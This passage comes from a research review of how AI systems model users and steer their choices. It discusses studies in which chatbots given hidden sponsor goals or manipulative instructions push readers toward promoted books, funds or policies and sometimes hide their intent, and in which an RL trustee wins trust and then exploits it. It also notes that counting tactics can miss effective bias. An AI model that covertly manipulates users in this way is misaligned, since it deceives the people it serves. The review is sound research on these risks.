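| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

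People disagreed with their own earlier answers about a fifth of the time, so no method could be expected to reach 100%. The best copies closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for everyone and the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. When the researchers deleted 80% of the interview transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

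An earlier version of this study became known for an 85% figure, which was the copies' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in the current data, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75% on the same measure.

The copies did much worse when the participants had real money at stake. In five economic games, in which players decide, for instance, how much to share with a stranger, the copies built from surveys and two-hour interviews had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the interviews did not help predict how generous a person would be. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

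*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. The study used copies of 2,058 Americans, built from their answers to 500 questions in a survey that took about two and a half hours (*Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and Peng, 2025). In an initial test, the copies matched participants' answers 88% as accurately as the participants matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

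Accuracy here is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. The full copies scored 0.748, copies given only demographics 0.746, and a model told nothing about the person 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629. The full copies' hundreds of extra answers helped rank people against each other, raising the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but a correlation of 0.197 means ordering only about 56% of pairs correctly. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, produced broadly similar results.

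The two studies probably disagree in large part because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from interviews on similar topics, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. A copy seems to be useful for questions similar to the material used to build it, but not much better than a stereotype for less similar ones.

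This is only partly reassuring about recommender systems, which seldom predict behavior unlike the behavior in their data. A video app predicts what someone will watch from thousands of records of what she has watched. It doesn't need to predict how she would behave in a dictator game, and the studies of digital twins provide little evidence about how well it predicts what she will watch.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

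Chatbots with memory build their user models more directly, from what people tell them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT stored about its users. Eighty regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it to the study. The histories of 65 of them contained memories, 2,050 in all.

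ChatGPT saves memories with a tool named "bio", which adds a short statement about the user to the account. In later conversations, the saved statements become part of the context, the text the model uses to generate its reply. One real entry records that a user has felt lonely despite having friends and family. If that user asks for weekend ideas a month later, the model can suggest a club instead of a solitary walk, even if the user doesn't mention loneliness again. Saving an entry doesn't retrain the model, and users can view, change and delete the entries.

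The main findings need some explanation:

- **96% of the entries came without a detected request.** The researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" and found them behind only 84 entries. They would have missed a request phrased in some other way, but probably not enough of them to alter the conclusion.
- **28% contained personal data as EU law defines it.** Names were the most common kind. Some 7% of all entries fell into the law's specially protected categories, usually health, and 35% of participants had health information stored. OpenAI's policy says that ChatGPT should not store such information unless the user asks. GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time, so these shares are approximate.
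- **52% contained psychological information.** This includes fears and beliefs, but nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded desires, a category broad enough to include ordinary preferences.
- **84% is the figure for grounding in what users said.** It is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories. It is therefore a measure of overlap, and common words inflate it.

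In a better test of faithfulness, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the lower ratings may be due to uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others reflect ChatGPT inferring slightly more than the history supported. For example, when a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported.

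The study shows that the profile contains information a persuader would want. A model based on Likes might estimate, with a wide margin of error, that someone is rather neurotic, whereas a memory can record that she fears failure, particularly in major career decisions, because she mentioned it. However, the study's 80 paid volunteers can't represent hundreds of millions of users, and it did not test whether the memories changed ChatGPT's replies or anyone's decisions. Later sections cover how companies use such material and whether it makes messages more persuasive.

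### Predicting a choice and changing it

Return to the online shop whose chatbot makes friendly conversation before recommending a speaker. Suppose it has two kinds of customer, with these invented chances of buying:

| | Without the chat | After the chat | Effect of the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Lonely customers | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

A model that predicts purchases will rank the enthusiasts first, and it will be right. But the chat hardly affects them. If the shop wants to know where 15 minutes of friendliness will pay, it needs the last column, which is

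$$\tau(x) = P(\text{buys} \mid \text{chat}, x) - P(\text{buys} \mid \text{no chat}, x)$$

where $x$ is what the shop knows about the customer and the only difference between the two cases is the chat. Past sales records may not reveal this. If the shop has so far offered the chat only to enthusiasts, its records show 82% of chatters buying and 10% of everyone else. The chat appears to add 72 points, when it has added 2.

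The straightforward remedy is to offer the chat to customers at random and compare the results. By a common rule of thumb, about 100 lonely customers in each group would usually be enough to detect the 15-point effect, but detecting the 2-point effect would take about 6,000 enthusiasts in each. Large platforms have enough customers for experiments of this size. After such an experiment, their user models become much more useful for steering, because the platforms can use them to find other customers who resemble those the chat worked on.

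Simulated people are not yet a good substitute for real people in experiments. Park and colleagues ran five psychology experiments on both their participants and simulated copies of them, and even the best-informed copies overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Peng and colleagues found that their copies reproduced the result of a famous experiment on default options, which was probably in the model's training data, but showed no default effect in a new experiment. This failure matters because defaults are among the simplest ways to steer a choice.

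The simulated copies in Park and colleagues' study put the five effects in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. Five experiments are too few to rely on, but an operator choosing between two sales pitches might need to know only which one works better. Some causal facts are also common knowledge, such as that discounts appeal to customers, so a shop can use them without running experiments.

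If a recommender trained by reinforcement learning varies its actions at random, it collects the evidence for the last column of the table as a by-product of training, even if nobody set out to run an experiment.

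## Laboratory experiments: how far AI systems can steer choices

In a laboratory experiment, researchers control which version of a system each person uses, so they can measure how each version affects people's choices. Three groups have run such experiments and recorded what participants did, and two also asked participants for their views. Participants clicked to earn pennies, picked a book they expected to receive, or gave up part of a bonus.

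### Steering by timing alone

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people without using any language. They built their system in two stages:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. It learned to predict a person's next choice from her choices and rewards so far.
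2. They froze this imitation person and trained a second network, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled what the imitation experienced next and earned a reward when the outcome suited the researchers' goal. Such training takes far more practice than human volunteers could provide.

The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 people, who repeatedly clicked on one of two squares and earned a cent for each smiling face that appeared. The adversary's goal was to steer each participant toward a target square that the researchers had picked in advance. The first network tracked the participant's history, and the adversary used it to decide, before each click, which squares would pay. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not just give the target more. Participants still chose the target 70% of the time.

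Simulations show how the adversary did this. It rewarded the target square until the player chose it consistently. It then placed rewards on the other square when she was unlikely to click it, so those rewards used up the quota without her seeing them. If she started choosing the other square, it briefly rewarded the target square more often to bring her back.

The timing had to suit the way people learn. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but it succeeded only 58% of the time against the network that imitated people.

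*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a competition on this kind of problem, in which teams used either mathematical models of choice or psychological principles to design reward schedules. The mathematical models worked better, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a quite simple schedule, which rewarded the target side in a regular pattern with widening gaps and suspended the pattern when the player chose the other side.

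In Dezfouli and colleagues' second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols and had no information about the individual player. The 139 people who played against it made slightly more errors, averaging 11.7 compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had put more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake.

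The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One trustee, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

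The same method can serve people as well as exploit them. The researchers trained another trustee to equalize the two players' earnings, and it left a smaller gap between them than the random trustee did. If an investor sent 10 units, the trustee returned about a third of the resulting 30, so both players ended the round with about 20.

The trust game comes closest to the worry about simple objectives. In the first two tasks, the researchers rewarded the adversary for steering people. They rewarded the selfish trustee only for its own earnings, and it learned to increase those earnings by first winning people's trust. The simulated recommenders described earlier also gave up early rewards to change their users, but the trustee's strategy worked on real people.

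These experiments did not need much data. The imitation networks were trained on data from 484, 770 and 232 people in the three tasks, and they were small. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* gives their sizes as ten, eight and three units. In the second and third tasks, the training data came from people who were shown random orders and random repayments, respectively, so the networks could learn how people respond to different orders and repayments. A platform that varies what it shows its users has similar records.

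Some people may also be easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed such adversaries with networks of only four units. In the choice task, the adversary changed how people behaved after going unrewarded but not after a reward. A person's usual pattern of choice predicted how much the adversary disrupted it, with a correlation of −0.60. An operator might use that to find people who are easier to steer. But if disruption means change from the usual pattern, some of the correlation is automatic, because people who start further from the adversary's goal have further to move.

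### A chatbot with books to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a task much closer to shopping than clicking on squares. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. After the experiment, the researchers found that they could not deliver e-books and paid out the retail price instead.

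The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be secretly sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others, and readers who ignored sponsorship would choose one about 20% of the time. Some readers used a search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot run by one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. All the chatbots put the sponsored book first in a row of suggestions, but their other instructions differed. The table gives the results as percentages.

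| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 10.7 | 3.6 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 32.4 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
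| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 38.2 | 33.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the neutral and persuading chatbots, because they had the same interface. Persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, so at least a third of readers chose a sponsored book instead of an unsponsored one because of what the chatbot wrote. Putting sponsored books first had little effect by itself, as the share of sponsored choices on the search page was not statistically distinguishable from 20%. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

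The models chose their own tactics. They almost always praised sponsored books, and their descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average than those of other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes or reading history more often, by 65 percentage points. They discouraged interest in the other books by adding caveats or describing them flatly. They rarely made outright false claims.

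### Whether readers noticed, and whether labels helped

After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The detection score is the average of these scores.

When the system only put sponsored books first, about 11% of readers reported bias, and their guesses about which books it had favoured were not much better than chance. When the chatbot used persuasion, the share doubled to 22%, but most readers still noticed nothing. Those who did notice could usually tell which books it was promoting, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

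Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. It still raised sponsored choices by 14 points over the neutral chatbot, compared with 34 points for open persuasion, but readers were no longer significantly more likely to report bias. Much of the drop in persuasion was associated with changes in the models' tactics, such as describing the other books more fully and appealing to the reader's own tastes only about half as often. An operator therefore faces a trade-off between sales and the risk of discovery.

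Labels and a warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, with a margin of error running from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 4. The drop was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the labels failed. Salvi and colleagues had planned the sample to detect effects of roughly 10 points, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also tested the two versions on separate groups of recruits, the unlabelled one in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. The data do rule out the possibility that these labels remove most of the effect, since sponsored choices were still nearly 29 points higher with labelled persuasion than with the neutral chatbot.

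It is harder to tell whether readers understood the labels. Only 40% reported any bias, despite the warning and the labels. Some may have overlooked the labels, while others may have known that a book was sponsored without thinking the chatbot's advice was biased. Readers who understood the labels and chose a sponsored book anyway resemble the man who read the shop's notice and still bought the speaker.

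### Harmless redirection or a replaced preference

To find out whether participants valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered each person $1 instead of it. In every version, more than 60% took the dollar. In a pilot with a $2 offer, almost everyone took the money. So most participants cared very little about their book, and people are presumably easier to steer when they care little about the choice.

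Readers who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books about as often as other readers did. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had really convinced people. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the figures cover everyone in each group, including the 39% whom the openly persuading chatbot failed to steer. The comparison with the search page is also imprecise, since persuasion could have done anything from lowering the share who kept the book by about 5 percentage points to raising it by about 14.

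The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1 point with the search page. Few people had kept the book to begin with, so a 5-point drop was a sizeable fraction of them. Of the roughly 152 readers who had kept theirs after open persuasion, 26 (about one in six) now took the dollar, compared with 10 of 133 (one in 13) on the search page.

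Some of these readers may have realised that they didn't want the book, while others may simply have disliked being deceived. The drop was just as large among readers who had seen the labels, perhaps because the debriefing, unlike the labels, described the experiment as a study of manipulation.

Readers rated their experience with the openly persuading chatbot at 4.16 on a five-point scale, the same as with the neutral chatbot and higher than with the search page (3.85). They were also about as confident that the book suited them after using the persuading chatbot (3.79) as after using the neutral one (3.84).

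The steering may have been harmless. The chatbots drew their suggestions from books that matched the reader's request, so a steered reader may just have swapped one suitable novel for another. But the chatbot may also have replaced the reader's preference with the sponsor's. If so, it gave her both the enthusiasm for one book and the doubts about the rest that she then used to judge her choice. Her satisfaction would be a result of the persuasion, so it could not show that the steering did her no harm.

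The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because it didn't measure how readers ranked the same books before the conversation or whether they read and enjoyed the one they chose. The harmless interpretation seems more likely here, because the promoted books were chosen at random and so were as good on average as the alternatives. A real sponsor might pay to promote something worse, such as an expensive loan, and a satisfied customer might not discover this for years.

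### Funds, policies and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues looked at subjects where a bad decision could matter more. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered one of three problems. Some judged a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Each person gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after one of three treatments:

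- Reading six cards with arguments slanted towards one side.
- Talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side but also had instructions not to deceive or invent facts.
- Talking with the same model when its instructions also called for specific manipulative tactics.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition, giving part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra $1 on their investment plan, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups and products were fictional, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

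The table gives the main results as shares of participants, calculated from the published counts. The figures for switching sides include only people who started on the side opposite the one the cards or chatbot favoured.

| Outcome | Slanted cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
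| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots had their largest effects in finance. The share of people who switched sides rose from 35% to 65% with the manipulative chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 3.44, though people were less than twice as likely to switch. Even a small move, such as from 49 to 51, counts as a switch.

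The study's second measure of belief required people already leaning the right way to move at least halfway to the end of the scale. In finance, 17% did so after reading the cards, 42% after talking to the chatbot with only a hidden goal, and 49% after talking to the manipulative one. The effect in finance therefore doesn't depend on people who were close to the midpoint.

Actions changed less than beliefs. The increase in petition signing was statistically significant, but the increase in donations was not. In the finance task, the share of people who staked their bonus rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, but the money went into whichever plan they had chosen. Some may have staked it because talking through the task made them more confident, not because the chatbot had persuaded them to favor its fund.

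In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and it was significantly worse at strengthening beliefs. The manipulative chatbot got more people to switch sides than the cards did, but it didn't get more people to pay for a trial. These results have at least two possible explanations. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, which may reflect its safety training. Any ranking of the three subjects by how easily people can be steered therefore depends partly on how persuasive the cards were.

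The cards were slanted too, so the experiment measures how much more a chatbot influences people than slanted reading does, which may understate the chatbot's total effect. The experiment also had no group that talked with a chatbot without a hidden goal, so some of the chatbot's advantage may come from conversation itself. The book experiment dealt with this problem better by including a neutral chatbot that did not try to persuade anyone.

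Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, for example, Indian participants changed their beliefs less but were more willing to act.

### Obvious tactics and effective ones

A developer would like to judge how dangerous a model is before release by counting its manipulative messages. Akbulut and colleagues tested this approach in the policy conversations. They had another language model check each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal.

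The manipulative chatbot gave over three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but was little more effective. As the table shows, 49% of people switched sides with it and 46% with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those in which it blamed out-groups or cast doubt on people and institutions around the participant were more likely to. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a chatbot may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting.

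The counts are rather uncertain, because the language model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with ordinary people on only 57% of difficult ones. Such errors would make any real link between tactics and success look weaker. The comparison between the two chatbots does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

Manipulative instructions helped the chatbot in health and finance. In health, they raised the share of people who switched sides by 14 percentage points compared with the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, and they strengthened beliefs more in both subjects. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't known whether a higher count would have predicted success in health or finance.

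The book experiment suggests another reason such counts may miss effective persuasion. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives, and next most likely when it described the alternatives flatly, though these are also correlations. A flat description of an alternative would not count as any of Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics. A tester could detect the bias only by comparing that description with the sponsored book's and knowing which book was sponsored.

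### Instructions, stakes and personal data

In both chatbot experiments, the researchers instructed the models to influence people, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots without such instructions. Akbulut and colleagues provide some limited evidence from conversations with simulated participants. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help someone decide, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal. Both figures are probably unreliable as estimates for real users, since the tactics were more than twice as common with simulated participants as with real ones in the conditions the researchers tried with both.

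The stakes were also low, and each experiment lasted a single session. People have more reason to check advice about their own savings than about an imaginary $1,000, but they may also trust a chatbot more after using it for months. None of the researchers checked later whether the effects lasted, so the experiments are much better evidence of steering than of any lasting change in what people want.

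The systems also had little personal data. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used only a player's choices during the session, and in the key-pressing task it did not have access to those choices. The book chatbots could use what readers told them about their tastes, and the more they tied sponsored books to those tastes, the more often readers chose one. But the sponsored books were selected at random, and Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could match products to customers and might do better. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation to future work.

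A system can evidently steer many choices without a detailed profile. These experiments don't show whether a profile would make it more effective, because none of them compared the same system with and without one.

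## Controlled comparisons: what personal data adds to persuasion

Few experiments have kept the persuader the same and varied only the information it has about the person, and their results conflict.

### Three messages instead of two

Suppose a charity is asking a religious, conservative man of 60 for money. A language model can write an appeal for someone like him, for nobody in particular, or for someone very unlike him, such as a young, left-wing woman who is not religious. Researchers call these tailored, generic and falsely tailored messages. The difference in persuasiveness between the tailored and generic messages is what the personal data adds. Researchers use the falsely tailored message to test whether the data has to be right. A model asked to write for a particular kind of person may write more vividly, so even the appeal written for the young woman might work on him.

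Many experiments leave out the generic message. If $T$, $G$ and $F$ are the average effects of tailored, generic and falsely tailored messages, then

$$T - F = (T - G) + (G - F)$$

Here $T - G$ is the gain from a correct profile and $G - F$ is the damage from a wrong one. An experiment that measures only $T - F$ can't separate them.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument on one of four political issues. Each argument was either tailored using one to nine of these facts, falsely tailored using facts that did not apply to the reader, or generic. Compared with a control group that read nothing, support for the policy was 4.83 percentage points higher after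 a tailored message, 6.20 after a generic one and 3.12 after a falsely tailored one.

Here $T - F$ is 1.71, the sum of −1.37 and 3.08. If the study had not included a generic message, tailoring would have appeared to help. Only the gap between generic and falsely tailored messages was statistically significant. Judging by the published p-value, the true effect of tailoring compared with a generic message is probably between 3.6 points worse and 0.8 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

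Some studies compare tailored messages from different writers. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements that a language model and human experts had written for people with particular personalities. The 400 participants preferred the model's versions 51.1% of the time. This suggests that a model can tailor about as well as an expert, but it doesn't show that tailoring helps, because both sets of advertisements were tailored.

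In other studies, every participant gets a tailored message. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) points out that a well-known experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories was designed this way. It also describes a series of experiments on political persuasion. After the first three, an analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth included a group that did not get personalised answers, and found no significant difference in persuasion between that group and those who did.

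### Advertisements that match a personality

The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from experiments on Facebook. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell used people's Likes to infer how extraverted or open to experience they were, then showed them advertisements that did or did not suit that trait. The experiments involved more than 3.5 million people, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. Matching advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than the others. These are relative increases, and very few people who see an online advertisement buy anything.

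The main criticism is that Facebook's software, not chance, determined who in each audience saw which advertisement. Such software looks for the people most likely to respond, who may differ from one advertisement to another. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a fair comparison needs a similar mix of users for each advertisement.

Suppose half of an audience are keen shoppers, who have a 10% chance of clicking on whichever of two advertisements they see, and the other half have a 2% chance. If the software shows the first advertisement to a group that is 80% keen shoppers and the second to an even mix, 8.4% of viewers will click on the first and 6% on the second. The first will appear 40% more effective, although the two work equally well.

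*Reply to Eckles et al*, by the researchers who ran the Facebook experiments, accepts that delivery algorithms can undermine field studies but argues that this is unlikely to explain their results. One point in their favour is that an advertisement that simply reached keener shoppers would do better in every audience, whereas the experiments found that advertisements did better when they matched the audience. However, software that learns who responds to each advertisement might also produce that pattern.

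The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) reports that researchers have since demonstrated such uneven delivery in a real test. It still recommends platform tests to advertisers who only want to know which advertisement will perform best on that platform. Delivery software also uses personal data, so if it caused some of the extra sales, the data helped sell things by determining who saw each advertisement, not by improving the message.

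*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) avoided the delivery problem by using online surveys. ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote the messages. In 20 of 33 tests, people responded significantly better to messages that matched their personality or values. Most of these tests had no generic message for comparison. They measured, for example, whether extraverts liked an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts more than introverts did.

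The last study did include one. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured and identified each person's most extreme trait. ChatGPT then wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. People who first saw the tailored Rome advertisement said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. This difference was 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.47. For the sneakers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant.

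The Rome result is encouraging for advertisers, but the effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and nobody paid for a trip. The study also had no falsely tailored advertisements, so something other than the match between advertisement and reader may have caused the effect. In the paper's examples, the generic Rome advertisement has about 70 words and the tailored ones have about 95 to 120. One of the tailored advertisements, for people low in conscientiousness, includes the line "who cares about schedules and plans?", which might also appeal to well-organised people when they are on holiday.

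### What the 81% figure compares

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic information about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of winning agreement than human opponents without it. The paper is often cited as proof that personal data makes AI much more persuasive.

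Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* that the comparison is with human opponents who had no personal data. The comparison therefore changes both the persuader and what the persuader knows.

The figure also refers to odds, not the number of people persuaded. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that when one side of a debate was more persuasive, that side was GPT-4 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sides were evenly matched. The 95% interval ran from 26% to 161% higher odds, or about 56% to 72% of those debates.

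The experiment included GPT-4 both with and without personal data, so comparing the two versions can isolate the data's effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each version's comparison with humans. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the data helped, but a significant advantage for only one version doesn't show that the two versions differ. The meta-analysis can't settle whether they do, because none of its other six studies used personalisation.

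It is easy to forget that the 81.2% figure comes from a comparison with humans. Dalmiere and colleagues used it as the effect of personalisation when they planned their own experiment. In that experiment, 835 people read texts on ten political questions, and all the AI-written texts were personalised. GPT-4's texts changed people's opinions no more than a neutral text did, so using a person's profile does not guarantee persuasion.

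### Political messages for particular voters

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues selected existing advertisements for each person instead of writing new ones. They first tested the advertisements on the public, then used machine learning to predict which one would work best on which kind of person. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro-targeting*, they randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups:

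- a control group
- people who saw the advertisement predicted to work best on them
- people who saw a random advertisement from the same set
- people who all saw the one that had tested best overall

When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, though mainly on one of the two issues tested. The benefit was smaller in a second experiment that also used targeting to choose which policy to promote to each person.

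People often count this as a negative result because matching on several characteristics worked no better than matching on one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". He meant targeting by many attributes, since targeting by one did help. Part of the dispute about microtargeting is therefore about what the word means. A campaign that shows different advertisements to Democrats and Republicans uses personal data, but not a detailed profile.

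Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

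- They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by such opinions and nine background facts.
- They used personal data in a reward model, a second model that predicts which of at least 12 draft replies will persuade the person most.

On average, personal data added 0.43 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Other changes mattered more:

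| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to a model already trained by its developer | 0.63 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to an open-source model | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
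| Using a later version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |

Personalisation had a statistically clear effect, but it was only about a twentieth of the 8.34 points of persuasion that a chatbot gained when simply instructed to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points, so personal data was worth roughly one or two more claims. This comparison is approximate because the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims. The claims also did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

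For the most advanced models, the effects of personalisation and post-training differed less than the paper's abstract suggests. Using a reward model made them 0.63 points more persuasive on average, not much more than personal data did. The larger gains came from post-training weaker models or from differences between versions that their developers had trained. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

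### Donations, advice and pulse rates

More recent experiments have moved beyond political opinions. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailored, generic and falsely tailored messages with real money, though only ten cents per person. Each participant saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide the money among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Tailored posts were written for the participant's age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity, while falsely tailored posts were written for someone who differed from the participant on all four.

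In the first study, with 658 Americans, tailored posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and falsely tailored posts raised less. In the second, 642 Americans gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to each tailored post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each falsely tailored one. The difference between tailored and generic posts was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent.

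Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study in the second, so better AI tailoring can't explain why the second study found a benefit. The new element was human writers who wrote for people like themselves. Participants also rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). Because all six posts competed for the same ten cents, the experiment is better at showing which charity people choose than whether tailoring makes them give more.

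Yazan and colleagues tested advice on an unfamiliar subject. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city where experts had recommended a budget to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant using GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It gave everyone the same arguments, but for half the participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The assistant's tone was also either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis.

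The neutral assistant that did not mention people's backgrounds reduced their confidence in the experts the most. Adding the personal analogies made it 7.1 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and adding warmth instead had almost the same effect. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. There was no detectable difference between the versions in their effect on people's decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds.

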